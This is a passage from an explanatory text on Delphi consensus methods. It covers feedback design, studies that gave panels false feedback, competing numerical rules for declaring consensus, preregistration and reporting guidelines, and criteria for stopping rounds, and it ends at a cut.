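A team can circulate panellists' comments word for word, which preserves their meaning but can reveal who wrote them and takes a long time to read when the panel is large. If the team summarises the comments instead, the panel depends on its judgment about which ones matter. Asking for reasons only from people whose ratings fall outside the middle half, as in Helmer-Hirschberg's version, keeps the reading short, but the panel never learns why anyone chose a middle rating.

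### Persuaded or outnumbered

B raised the rating from 4 to 6 in round two. Perhaps B had worried about staff time and was reassured by the comment that a nurse can do the test in a few minutes. In that case B learned something from another panellist. But B may instead have skipped the comments, seen that the median was 6, and changed the rating to match.

Moving towards the median can be reasonable. If six other specialists have thought about a question separately and most of them disagree with B, they may well know something that B doesn't, though B still hasn't found out what it is. But if they all learned the same outdated rule in training, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

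The final ratings would be the same whether panelists changed them because of the arguments or to match the majority. Comparing them with the first-round ratings doesn't help much, because the majority usually also writes most of the comments, so the arguments and the numbers push a dissenter in the same direction. Some ratings would also have changed without any feedback, as the knee patients' ratings did when Lange and colleagues asked them twice.

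A record from 1973 shows how hard it can be to tell why a panelist changed an estimate. Bank employees in Kiel answered questions about German finance at computer terminals, which showed them the group's median and the reasons given by people with unusually high or low estimates. One group of seven estimated the value of the fixed-interest securities that German banks had bought in 1972. In the record, which Brockhoff reprints in *Performance of Forecasting Groups*, the first estimates ran from 21.5 to 50 billion marks, with a median of 45 billion. A participant who had said 50 billion explained that 1972 had been an especially good year for selling securities. The participant who had said 21.5 billion then raised that estimate to about 40 billion. This person had seen the explanation and the median together, so either could have caused the change.

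To separate the two, a team would have to divide its panel at random into four groups that see only the numbers, only the comments, both, or neither. None of the experiments below does all of this, but several test part of it.

In *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970), Dalkey, Brown and Cochran asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers after feedback. When the feedback included a relevant fact as well as the median and quartiles, people changed more answers, and the answers became more accurate. But a fact supplied by researchers is probably more convincing than an anonymous colleague's opinion. In a 1996 experiment by Gene Rowe and George Wright, which Barrios and colleagues cite in the study described below, people who saw one another's reasons changed their answers less than people who saw statistics. Reasons can also help a minority keep its view, since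 a dissenter may find the majority's case weak.

### What happens when the feedback is false

Researchers can also isolate the effect of the numbers by showing panellists an invented median. If panellists move towards it, their colleagues' knowledge cannot explain the shift, because the median did not come from their colleagues' ratings.

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cites three studies that gave panellists false feedback between rounds. In each, the average second-round rating moved towards the false figures. The best-known experiments of this kind are by Cyphert and Gant and by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, both from the 1970s. Cyphert and Gant asked people about goals for a school of education in Virginia and falsely reported that an unpopular goal had received high ratings. Its real ratings then rose. OBrien concludes that a Delphi study can guide opinion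 as well as collect it.

Goals have no correct answer, so people may have cared too little about them to resist the feedback. *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005) used a task with correct answers. Participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes and received false figures presented as the group's response. Most of them moved towards these figures, and further rounds strengthened the effect. Their confidence in their answers also mostly rose, so asking panellists how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

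These experiments show that numbers alone can change ratings, but not how much of the change in an honest study has this cause. The participants had no reason to suspect that the feedback was false, and believing that a group of qualified people had reached a different answer is a fairly good reason to reconsider. Even in an honest study, though, a spreadsheet error in the feedback could shift a panel's ratings in the same way as a deliberate lie.

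### Large and small majorities

In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) examined how panellists react to majorities of different sizes. They used five real Delphi studies, in which a total of 628 mental health professionals completed both of the rounds compared. Each professional judged 160 to 184 aspects of functioning as relevant or not relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. Before judging each aspect again in the final round, they saw their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called it relevant, but no comments.

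The percentage of panelists who called an aspect relevant usually rose further if it was already at least 75% and usually fell if it was lower. The odds of a rise were about 15 times as high for aspects at or above 75% as for those below.

The effect on individual dissenters looks large. Going by the published averages, nearly half of the answers that opposed a majority of 75% or more switched to the majority's side, while about 4% of the majority's answers switched the other way. But there were few dissenting answers, so these switches raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on average. Some of the dissenting answers were probably slips that people would have corrected anyway.

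The study had no group that answered again without feedback. Across all five panels, 11.2% of the answers changed, which is close to the 12% that the knee patients changed on a three-point scale without feedback. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the feedback had an effect, because random changes would tend to lower very high percentages, and these rose.

Barrios and colleagues describe panellists as shifting against the group on aspects with less than 75% agreement. This is misleading for some aspects, because they defined agreement as the share of the panel that answered "relevant". When that share falls from 40% to 30%, panellists are joining the majority. A fall from 65% to 55% does go against the majority, but the instructions may explain it. The team had asked for the shortest list that covered the main needs, so a panellist who saw 65% could reasonably conclude that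 the aspect wasn't essential.

The researchers recommend 75% agreement as the threshold for consensus because opinions moved in different directions above and below it, but that recommendation doesn't follow from the finding. The turning point might have been lower if they had asked for a long list, and it doesn't show that a panel with 75% agreement is more likely to be right.

### Showing panellists their earlier answers

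A panellist who rated 45 items two months ago won't remember most of the ratings. Without a reminder, panellist B might give the swallowing test a 5 in round two and not realise that they rated it differently in round one.

Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, randomly assigned the experts in a real Delphi study to receive feedback with or without their own first ratings. According to Schifano and Niederberger, the study was about urban sustainability, and experts who saw their earlier ratings changed them less often. The experiment couldn't establish whether this affected the final level of consensus.

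Reminding panellists of their earlier ratings may prevent accidental changes, which would make the remaining changes more meaningful. Alternatively, panellists may keep their ratings because they like to be consistent. The reminder could then help dissenters resist pressure from the majority, but also make them less responsive to good arguments. Showing the earlier rating seems better on balance, since panellists can't reconsider an opinion they have forgotten. More than half of the reviewed studies didn't report doing so.

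### Separate results for patients and professionals

When a panel includes several groups, the team can show each person the results of their own group only, the results of every group separately, or one combined result. The choice matters when groups disagree. If patients rate an outcome 9 and surgeons rate it 4, a surgeon who sees only other surgeons' ratings does not learn from the feedback that patients care about it.

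In 2016, Brookes and colleagues published three randomised trials, each run within a Delphi survey, that compared showing participants only their own group's results with showing them the results of several groups. Schifano and Niederberger report that patients and professionals agreed more closely with each other when they saw several groups' results.

MacLennan, Kirkham and Williamson (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, tested all three options in a survey on prostate cancer and found no evidence of a difference. But the participants had largely agreed from the start, so no form of feedback could have brought them much closer together. The trial therefore gives little reason to doubt the effect that Brookes and colleagues found, though it doesn't confirm it.

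Ratings can inform panelists even without written arguments. A surgeon judging how much an outcome matters to patients learns something relevant from the patients' median rating, even if no patient writes a comment, but much less from seeing that most other surgeons disagree. This is a reason to show each group's ratings separately, at least when each group is large enough to hide its members' individual ratings.

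### The reasons panellists give

In *“Vicarious thinking” was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) examined the reasons people gave for changing their ratings in three surveys used to choose outcomes for cancer trials. Participants in the anal and gastric cancer surveys were asked for a reason whenever their rating crossed from one band to another, such as from 6 to 7. Those in the prostate cancer survey, which came from MacLennan's trial, were asked once at the end. The team could sort 2,068 of the 2,298 reasons into themes.

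The most common reason was having had time to reflect (23%), followed by what Fish and colleagues call vicarious thinking (21%), which means considering an outcome from someone else's point of view. About two thirds of the vicarious thinking reasons, or 14% of all classified reasons, mentioned other participants' scores, so feedback was an acknowledged influence but far from the main one. Other people cited the outcome's effect on life or health, its importance, or their own experience of the illness.

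| Survey | Time between rounds | "Time to reflect", all participants | Vicarious thinking, professionals | Vicarious thinking, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 4 weeks | 16% | 48% | 13% |
| Gastric cancer | 8 weeks | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| Prostate cancer | 19 weeks | 38% | 67% | 21% |

In every survey, professionals cited vicarious thinking about three times as often as patients did. When professionals said whose scores had influenced them, they usually named patients. This suggests another explanation for MacLennan's result. About two thirds of the participants in that trial were patients, and if patients pay little attention to other groups' scores, seeing different scores would hardly change their ratings.

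People also cited reflection more often when the gap between rounds was longer. This could easily be a coincidence, because there were only three surveys and they differed in many other ways.

These answers need some caution because, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge, people may not know why they changed a rating, or may give a reason that sounds acceptable. Someone who had also seen that they were in the minority could write only "I had time to reflect", which is more flattering. People who reflected had also just seen a chart of everyone's scores, and may have been reflecting on that. Many gave no reason. In the gastric cancer survey, only 191 of the 662 people who completed the second round gave one.

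The number of outcomes that reached consensus rose between rounds from 12 to 14, 11 to 13 and 9 to 13. Fish and colleagues take this as support for using a Delphi survey instead of a single questionnaire to build consensus. But the increases are small, and between 9% and 31% of the participants had dropped out by the second round. If reflection was the main cause, a second questionnaire without any feedback might have produced a similar increase.

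### How teams handle comments

If ratings should change because of arguments, the comments are the most important part of the feedback, yet they get much less care than the numbers. Of the reviewed studies, 62% didn't report how they had analysed the comments, or 68% if the 26 studies to which the question didn't apply are excluded. Readers of those studies can't tell whether the panel saw every argument, a fair summary, or only the points that interested the research team.

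The studies that did name a method mostly used content analysis (14%) or thematic analysis (13%). Both methods usually involve sorting text into topics, which can work badly for a debate. For example, the two comments on B's feedback sheet both belong under "staffing". A summary that reported two comments about staffing would be accurate but useless, because it would omit that one supports the item and the other opposes it.

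A newer method, AQUA (Argument-based QUalitative Analysis strategy), starts from the arguments in the answers. Schifano and Niederberger describe it as the first strategy made for open-ended answers in Delphi studies. It came out after they had written their review, and they leave open whether it will change practice. For the swallowing test, an argument-based summary could list the arguments for and against the item and the objections nobody has answered. It would also make it harder to drop an objection just because only one person raised it. A team still has to decide what counts as an argument and when two comments contain the same one, so it has as much discretion as when it merges items.

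### The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, go further and use the reasons to decide whether a panel agrees. Their design combines a small panel of senior experts, a human facilitator and a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts must justify every rating in writing. The facilitator sorts the justifications into seven types, such as evidence, practical experience or conditions that apply only to certain people. If experts' ratings differ but their reasons show they have different conditions in mind, the facilitator can record a "conditional consensus".

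Sharing reasons between rounds helps because ratings alone don't show the reasoning behind them. Two coaches who agree about both experienced athletes and beginners might still give "train to exhaustion" a 5 and a 2 because each has a different group in mind. People can also give similar ratings for different reasons. In one part of the project, eight less experienced practitioners gave ratings that pointed the same way as the senior experts' in 65% of cases, but only 38% of their justifications followed the same reasoning.

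Speed and Metwally tested the design in three phases:

- **Old results.** Gemini tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, using only public sources from before each one. It fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions, according to the results section, though the discussion gives a different figure, 84% of 32.
- **A new panel.** Gemini and six sleep specialists rated the same 20 statements about insomnia. Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the panel's majority for 19 of them. It gave no reasons based on experience or practical constraints, while the specialists gave both.
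- **Full use.** Two panels of six senior experts rated 143 items on endurance training and 159 on strength and mixed training. The first panel reached some form of consensus on 92% of its items, and the second apparently on all of them.

The match with old results is weak evidence of good judgment. The model's training data may have included the published conclusions, or articles repeating them, and an instruction to use only earlier sources can't remove what it has already learned. The high rates of consensus depend heavily on the new category, conditional consensus, which by definition means that the ratings varied. On the strength panel, 94 of the 159 items fell into this category. One facilitator sorted the justifications, and nobody else repeated the sorting to check the result. Google funded the work and employed both researchers.

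Despite the design's name, the facilitator, not the language model, sorted the experts' justifications, and did so by hand. The model helped to prepare the questionnaires and answered them as an extra respondent. The new panels completed only one round, so the experts never saw one another's reasons and couldn't revise their ratings in response. By Schifano and Niederberger's criteria, these panels therefore weren't Delphi studies. The design may describe what experts think better, but its tests can't show whether better-organised comments would lead panellists to change their ratings for better reasons.

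## Rules for declaring consensus and the discretion they leave

Most study teams decide whether a panel agrees by applying a numerical rule to its ratings. Suppose twelve panellists have rated an item from 1 to 9, with these results:

2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9

Nine of the panelists support the item, most of them only mildly, and three clearly oppose it. The table applies eight consensus rules to these ratings, all of kinds that Delphi teams use. The item passes three of the rules and fails five.

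| Rule | Result for the twelve ratings | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate the item 7 to 9 | 75% | Yes |
| At least 80% rate the item 7 to 9 | 75% | No |
| At least 75% choose the same rating | 50% | No |
| Median of at least 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Mean of at least 7 | 6.2 | No |
| IQR of no more than 2 | 2.5 | No |
| At least 70% rate it 7 to 9 and under 15% rate it 1 to 3 | 75% and 25% | No |
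| RAND/UCLA rule for agreement | 3 ratings outside 7 to 9, with 3 allowed | Yes |

### Percentage agreement

The most common kind of rule sets a minimum for percentage agreement:

percentage agreement = 100 × (ratings in the chosen part of the scale) ÷ (all ratings)

Here 9 of the 12 ratings, or 75%, lie between 7 and 9. The team has to choose both which part of the scale counts as agreement and what percentage of ratings must fall within it. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, a Canadian study of genetic services required more than 75% of panellists to choose exactly the same point on a Likert scale. Under that rule the item falls far short, because only half the panel gave its most common rating, 7.

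Two small studies can report different consensus thresholds and still have applied the same rule, because each panelist makes up a large share of the vote. In a panel of twelve, each person accounts for 8.3 percentage points. Eight supporters make 67% and nine make 75%, so a 70% threshold and a 75% threshold both require nine. In a panel of seven, a 70% threshold requires five supporters, while 75% and 80% both require six.

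Percentage agreement doesn't show what the remaining panellists think. If nine of twelve panellists support an item, the result is 75% whether the other three all rate it 6 or all rate it 1. The measure also equates support for an item with agreement among panellists. An item that all twelve rate 1 scores 0%, even though they all agree. Unless the team has a matching rule for rejection, its report will list that item under "no consensus", alongside items that divided the panel evenly.

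### The median, the mean and the spread

A median cut-off is even less informative about agreement, because it shows little more than that at least half the panel is in favour. With twelve ratings, the median is the average of the sixth and seventh in order, so it could be 7 even if five panellists rated the item 1.

The mean does reflect the low ratings, which pull it down to 6.2. But ten 6s and two 7s would give exactly the same mean, and that panel would agree almost perfectly. Neither average can distinguish a divided panel from a lukewarm one, which is why many teams add a limit on the spread of the ratings. The two usual measures are the IQR and the standard deviation, which has this formula:

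standard deviation = √(sum of squared distances from the mean ÷ (number of ratings − 1))

The standard deviation of the twelve ratings is 2.4. Without the three low ones it would be 0.7, so a few dissenters can account for most of it. The IQR changes more abruptly with dissent. The first quartile is 5, the median of the lower six ratings, and the third quartile is 7.5, so the IQR is 2.5. If the panellist who gave a 3 had given a 7, the IQR would be 0.5, well within a limit of 2, even though two people still rated the item 2.

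Statisticians also calculate quartiles in several ways. The method above takes the median of each half of the ratings. Microsoft Excel's two quartile functions use other methods, and for these twelve ratings QUARTILE.INC gives an IQR of 1.25 and QUARTILE.EXC gives 3.75. The item passes a limit of 2 with the first function and fails with the second, so a team that announces its limit in advance, but not its quartile method, can still reach either verdict.

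A limit on spread is not enough on its own, since a panel that unanimously rates an item 5 has an IQR of 0. Teams therefore combine it with another condition. In *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification*, a study of how schools can spot mental health difficulties, an item reached consensus if its IQR was no more than 2 and either at least 70% of a panel rated it 7 to 9 or at least 70% rated it 1 to 3. Under this rule, a panel can reach consensus to reject an item as well as to support it. The twelve ratings would not meet the IQR limit, at least if the team calculated the quartiles as the medians of the two halves.

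### Letting a minority block an item

Teams that develop core outcome sets often require at least 70% of the panel to rate an outcome 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% to rate it 1 to 3. Schifano and Niederberger give an example on a seven-point scale, where at least 70% must choose 6 or 7 and fewer than 15% may choose 1 or 2. The second condition lets a small, strongly opposed minority block an item. It takes two low ratings (17%) to do so in a panel of twelve, and only one in a panel of six or fewer.

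Small differences in wording can change whether an item reaches consensus. The kidney cancer plan described earlier allows "no more than 15%" of ratings at the low end, while other teams require "under 15%". If 3 of 20 panelists give low ratings, that is exactly 15%, so the item meets the first limit but not the second.

The two-sided rule doesn't count mild doubts as opposition. If the three opponents in the example had rated the item 4, it would have passed with 75% in favor and 0% opposed. A team may want this. A core outcome set is meant to be measured in every future trial in a field, so it seems reasonable to take strong objections more seriously than a lack of enthusiasm.

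The RAND/UCLA method also looks at both ends of the scale, but it takes a larger minority to change the verdict. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* reproduces the default definitions:

| Panel size | Agreement: ratings outside the three-point band that contains the median | Disagreement: ratings in each of the bands 1–3 and 7–9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 2 or fewer | 3 or more |
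| 11–13 | 3 or fewer | 4 or more |
| 14–16 | 4 or fewer | 5 or more |

For the panel sizes in the table, agreement amounts to requiring between 71% and 80% of the ratings to fall in the same band. The median of the twelve ratings is 7, and only three ratings fall outside the 7–9 band, so the panel agrees. Disagreement would require at least four ratings from 1 to 3 and at least four from 7 to 9. Since the median is in the 7–9 band and there is no disagreement, the method classifies the treatment as appropriate.

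Changing one rating could overturn that verdict. If one of the panellists who gave a 7 had given a 3, there would be four low ratings and eight high ones. The median would still be 7, but the panel would count as disagreeing and the treatment as uncertain. The definitions also allow for panels that neither agree nor disagree, such as one with three low ratings, two middle ones and seven high ones. But a panel of twelve with no middle ratings can go straight from agreement to disagreement when a single rating changes.

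### Measures for a whole list

Some teams ask panellists to rank items instead of rating them. They can then calculate Kendall's W, which runs from 0, when the rankings have nothing in common overall, to 1, when every panellist gives the same ranking. If *m* panellists rank *n* items without ties, the formula is:

W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

To find S, the team adds up the ranks each item received, subtracts the average total from each item's total, and adds up the squares of the differences.

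Suppose four panellists rank four research topics. Two choose the order A, B, C, D and two choose B, A, C, D. The rank totals are 6, 6, 12 and 16, with an average of 10. The squared differences from that average are 16, 16, 4 and 36, so S is 72 and W is 12 × 72 ÷ (16 × 60) = 0.9. This is close to perfect agreement, yet the panel is evenly split on which topic should come first. W measures agreement on the whole ranking, so it is the wrong measure if the sponsor can fund only one topic.

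W can't be calculated for a single item, so it can't be applied to the twelve ratings. It also doesn't measure how important panellists think the items are, since they can rank a list identically even if half consider every item essential and the rest consider every item useless. Teams sometimes report that W is statistically significant, but this shows only that the rankings are more alike than random ones would be. With 30 panellists and ten items, a W of just 0.1 is significant (p is about 0.001).

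A stranger criterion is Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test give consistent scores. *Designing a Standardized Laparoscopy Curriculum for Gynecology Residents* (Shore, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2015) defined consensus in advance as an alpha of at least 0.80, and its panel of 39 experts reached 0.85 in the first round. If the team treated each expert as one question in a test, an average correlation of only about 0.09 between the experts' ratings would be enough for an alpha of 0.80, so the size of the panel alone would make a high alpha likely. If the team treated the curriculum items as the questions, alpha would measure whether experts who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly, and it couldn't be calculated if all the experts gave identical ratings.

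### What teams choose in practice

In the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% of teams judged consensus by percentage agreement, about a fifth used a median or mean, about a fifth used a measure of spread, and 2% used a statistic such as Kendall's W. Some teams used more than one of these. The thresholds for percentage agreement ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. The most common were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67), and 75% (49).

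Readers can't always reconstruct the rule, even when a study reports its threshold. In 12% of the studies, it was unclear which points on the scale counted as agreement. The figure for the whole field is probably higher, because the review left out the worst-reported papers. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites an earlier review by de Meyrick that found 33 different methods of identifying consensus in 126 studies.

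A team choosing a consensus threshold can find support for a wide range of majorities. *Predictors of Recurrent Sickness Absence Due to Depressive Disorders* cites methodologists who recommended 51%, 70% and 80%, but used 75% itself.

Some teams grade consensus instead of setting a single threshold, but the grades vary too. Schifano and Niederberger would like researchers across disciplines to agree on a recommended definition, and they mention two existing sets of grades as possible models. In one, 70% agreement counts as "high" consensus, 60% as "moderate" and 50% as "low". The other requires 95% for "strong consensus", 75% for "consensus" and 50% for "majority agreement". An item with 72% agreement would have "high" consensus under the first set but only "majority agreement" under the second.

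Readers often can't tell whether a team defined consensus before or after it saw the ratings. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 36% of the studies reported setting the definition in advance, 3% reported setting it afterwards, and 61% didn't report the timing. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from all fields, published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 aimed to assess consensus, 72 defined it, and 64 defined it in advance. In 86 studies, the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of the 86 had specified a threshold beforehand. For the other 44, a reader can't rule out that the team chose a definition that the ratings already met.

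### One set of ratings, 25 definitions

Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, measured how much a team could change its result by choosing a definition of consensus after seeing the ratings. They applied 25 definitions from the literature to the ratings from several completed Delphi studies. Depending on the definition, between 0% and 84% of the items reached consensus, although the ratings were the same throughout.

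Khodyakov and colleagues sort the definitions into five types: a cut-off for the median, a cut-off for the mean, each of these combined with a measure of spread, and a level of agreement. A median cut-off alone can accept items that divide the panel, as the twelve ratings show, while a combined rule can reject an item for its low average, its wide spread or both. Some of the range therefore comes from different ideas of what consensus is, not just from how strict each definition is.

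The range from 0% to 84% shows what a team could report if nothing limited its choice of definition. It doesn't show how often teams exploit this freedom, and few would choose a definition under which nothing passes. Teams are mostly tempted to choose lenient definitions, because a list of agreed recommendations is easier to publish than a report that the experts couldn't agree.

Most teams also choose from a much narrower range than those 25 definitions, but even a small change in the threshold can affect how many statements count as agreed. In *Delphi based consensus study into planning for chemical incidents*, Crawford, Mackway-Jones and colleagues (2004) counted 183 of 322 statements as agreed, or 57%. Of these, 148 had more than 94% agreement and the other 35 had more than 89%. Requiring more than 94% for every statement would have reduced the share to 46%.

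### How consensus measures behave in simulations

The characteristics of a study can also affect its consensus measure. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, ran 1,000 computer simulations of a three-round Delphi study. They varied the number of panellists from 6 to 50, the number of questions from 6 to 40, and how readily the simulated panellists moved towards the group's opinion. They calculated nine measures of consensus and expressed how strongly each depended on these characteristics on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

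One of the nine was pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of panellists who gave the same answer. The twelve panellists in the example form 66 pairs, and in 17 of them (26%) both people gave the same rating. If any two ratings in the same band count as the same answer, the figure rises to 39 pairs (59%).

The number of questions hardly mattered for any measure. The number of panellists mattered more for the IQR than for any other measure, with a dependency of 0.396 compared with 0.130 for the next highest. This makes sense because the quartiles of a small panel depend on very few ratings, as the jump from 2.5 to 0.5 showed. An IQR limit that works well for 50 panellists may therefore be unreliable for eight.

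The tendency to conform produced the opposite pattern, with the IQR least affected (0.083) and a variant of pairwise agreement close behind (0.087). For the other seven measures, the dependency was between 0.200 and 0.504. These seven can therefore differ between two panels partly because the members of one give way more easily, so a high value may not reflect persuasion. The exact figures probably won't carry over to a real panel, because the simulated panellists followed rules that the researchers wrote, and real experts may conform more on some questions than on others. The finding about the IQR and panel size is more likely to hold, because it follows largely from how quartiles work.

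### Judgment calls within a fixed rule

A threshold set in advance still leaves decisions about what counts towards it. An earlier section described two of these, how to treat "slightly agree" and whether "don't know" answers belong in the denominator, and a third is how to treat neutral votes. In *Neonatal and pediatric nutritional care*, a study on feeding infants with congenital heart disease, panellists rated statements on a five-point scale. The team counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as agreement and the other three options, including "neutral", as opposing votes. Consensus required at least 80% agreement or at least 80% disagreement. If opposing votes counted as disagreement, an entirely neutral panel would have reached consensus against the statement.

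In the second round, the team also called or emailed panellists who had voted "neutral" on critical statements to clarify their positions. This could help establish whether they had understood the question. But because neutral votes already counted as opposition, any change of vote after this contact could raise the percentage agreement but not lower it. A fairer procedure would also have contacted some panellists who agreed.

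*Measurable Residual Disease Testing in Multiple Myeloma Routine Clinical Practice*, a study on testing for cancer cells that remain after treatment, set its consensus threshold in advance at 75%, or 46 of 61 respondents. For some questions, no single answer reached that threshold. The study then grouped similar answers into a general course of action and recorded "clustered consensus" if 75% of respondents supported the group.

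Grouping answers can be sensible. If half the panel wants to test after six months and the other half after twelve, everyone agrees on testing. But the broader the group, the easier it is to reach 75% agreement, and a team that forms its groups after seeing the answers can often find one broad enough. Labelling grouped consensus separately at least lets readers see that the panel didn't agree on a specific answer.

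### Registering the rule in advance

Grant and colleagues propose preregistration as the remedy. A team deposits its analysis plan in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, before it collects any ratings. The registry records the date, so anyone can later compare the plan with the published analysis. Khodyakov and colleagues, whose manual shares two authors with the Grant study, recommend registration for Delphi studies in particular because an analysis chosen after the ratings are collected can undermine the credibility of a consensus.

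A team can still change its plan after registering it. If it discovers that half the panel misunderstood the scale, for example, it would be foolish to stick to the plan. But registration makes the change visible, and the team has to explain it.

The plan also has to be specific enough to check the results against. "We will define consensus as 75% agreement" leaves open which ratings count, how "don't know" answers are treated, whether the rule applies to each group or to the whole panel, and what the team will do with items that never reach the threshold. A plan that sets a maximum IQR should also state how the quartiles will be calculated. A simple test is to give the plan and a set of invented ratings to two people who have never discussed the study. If they disagree about whether any item reached consensus, the plan is too vague.

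### Three reporting guidelines

A guideline can't stop a team from choosing its rule late, but it can make silence about the choice more conspicuous. Three guidelines cover Delphi studies:

- **CREDES** (2017) grew out of a review of Delphi studies in palliative care and covers both conducting and reporting them. Khodyakov and colleagues cite its advice to define consensus before the study starts, and to decide in advance how to handle items that don't reach it after several rounds.
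- **ACCORD** (2024) applies to all consensus methods in biomedicine, including meetings. It asks researchers to be open about their materials, their funding, the people involved and their procedures, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result.
- **DELPHISTAR** (2024) is specific to Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. According to *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which presents the guideline, researchers should report the definition of consensus, the criterion for ending the study, the number of rounds and the aim of each, the design of the feedback, how they dealt with dissent, and how they analysed both ratings and comments. They should also report any analysis by subgroup, any weighting of the groups, and any unexpected events.

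ACCORD and DELPHISTAR were themselves developed through Delphi studies. ACCORD's team recruited 72 panellists, of whom 51 completed the third round, and the process, including later meetings, cut a list of 56 candidate items to 35. The panels were deciding what readers need to know, not whether the Delphi method works, which limits the circularity. Still, the contents of both checklists depend on consensus rules. The DELPHISTAR panel didn't reach its threshold on whether researchers should report their analysis software, so the guideline doesn't require it. With a lower threshold, it might have.

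The same panel didn't agree that researchers should report panellists' sociodemographic characteristics or information about their competence. Competence is hard to define and measure, as some members commented, but leaving it out is odd because readers have little reason to care what a panel agrees on unless its members know the subject.

### Has reporting improved?

The evidence so far doesn't show a clear improvement in reporting since CREDES. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed studies published between 2018 and 2021, and most still didn't say when the team had defined consensus. In that review, 36% of studies had defined it in advance, compared with 64 of 100 in Diamond and colleagues' older sample. This difference doesn't prove that reporting got worse, because the two reviews covered different fields and selected their studies differently.

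The share of Delphi studies that report setting their consensus criteria in advance varies by field. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites a review of studies in nursing education, where 45% did so, and one of studies in palliative care, where 88% did. The palliative care review led to the CREDES guideline, so the guideline can't explain the high figure.

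ACCORD and DELPHISTAR are too recent for most published studies to have followed them. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology*, the systematic review done in preparation for ACCORD, found 18 relevant publications, most of which concluded that reporting needed to improve. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, found 70 papers that named the type of Delphi used but only 19 with an explicit study protocol. To find out whether a guideline helps, researchers would have to compare similar studies from before and after its publication, ideally in both journals that require the checklist and journals that don't.

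### A registered threshold without a reason

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* follows most of the guidelines' recommendations. In a multi-analyst study, several research groups independently analyse the same data, which shows how far the result depends on the analysts' choices. (Grant and colleagues did something similar as a single group when they applied 25 definitions of consensus to the same ratings.) The guidance team recruited 50 methodology experts for a Delphi study with ready-made items. It registered its plan on 11 November 2020, listed its minor departures from that plan, and reported that the procedure satisfied CREDES.

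Under the registered rule, an item needed a median rating of at least 6 and an interquartile range (IQR) of no more than 2. In the published review of the guidance, a referee still asked why the team had chosen this threshold and hadn't required a minimum level of satisfaction, since two items had each received a rating of 1, the strongest possible disagreement. An item can meet the IQR limit despite such a rating because, in a panel that size, a single rating at the bottom of the scale barely affects the middle half of the ratings.

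Registration had ruled out the suspicion that the team picked the threshold to suit the ratings, but it didn't settle the referee's questions about why a median and an IQR were the right test and why one expert's total rejection shouldn't matter. A team can answer such questions only by considering how the result will be used. If wrongly accepting an item could harm patients, letting a small minority block items seems worthwhile, even though the panel loses some items. If the panel is compiling optional advice, as this one was, a more lenient rule does less damage. In the studies described here, teams more often cite an earlier study or a range of usual thresholds, which shows that a choice is common but not that it suits the purpose.

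Even a well-argued rule reduces the ratings to a yes or a no, and readers may have different purposes from the team. Khodyakov and colleagues advise teams to show panellists how many people chose each rating. Publishing these counts for every item would let readers apply their own rules. For the item at the start of this section, the counts for ratings 1 to 9 are 0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 6, 2 and 1. Readers can use them to check all eight verdicts in the table and see that three panellists opposed the item, which "75% agreement" alone does not show.

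## When to stop: convergence, stability and the number of rounds

After each round, the study team has to decide whether to ask the panel again. It may stop when the ratings have moved closer together (convergence), stopped changing (stability), or met the consensus rule. An item can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two.

Suppose eight panellists, A to H, rate three items from 1 to 9, and consensus requires at least 75% of them to choose 7 to 9:

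| Item | Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Rated 7 to 9 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | One | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 25% | 2.7 |
| | Two | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 0.8 |
| Split | One | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 50% | 3.3 |
| | Two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Falling | One | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 0.5 |
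| | Two | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 88% | 0.5 |

The ratings of the narrowing item converge on the middle of the scale, so the item is further from consensus than before. The split item is perfectly stable, but half the panel opposes it. The falling item meets the consensus rule in both rounds, yet all eight panellists have lowered their ratings. If each of them lowered their rating by one more point in round three, the item would no longer meet the rule.

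The team can reasonably stop asking about the split item and report that the panel disagrees. It has less reason to stop asking about the falling item, even though it is the only one of the three that counts as agreed.

### Unchanged scores read as consensus

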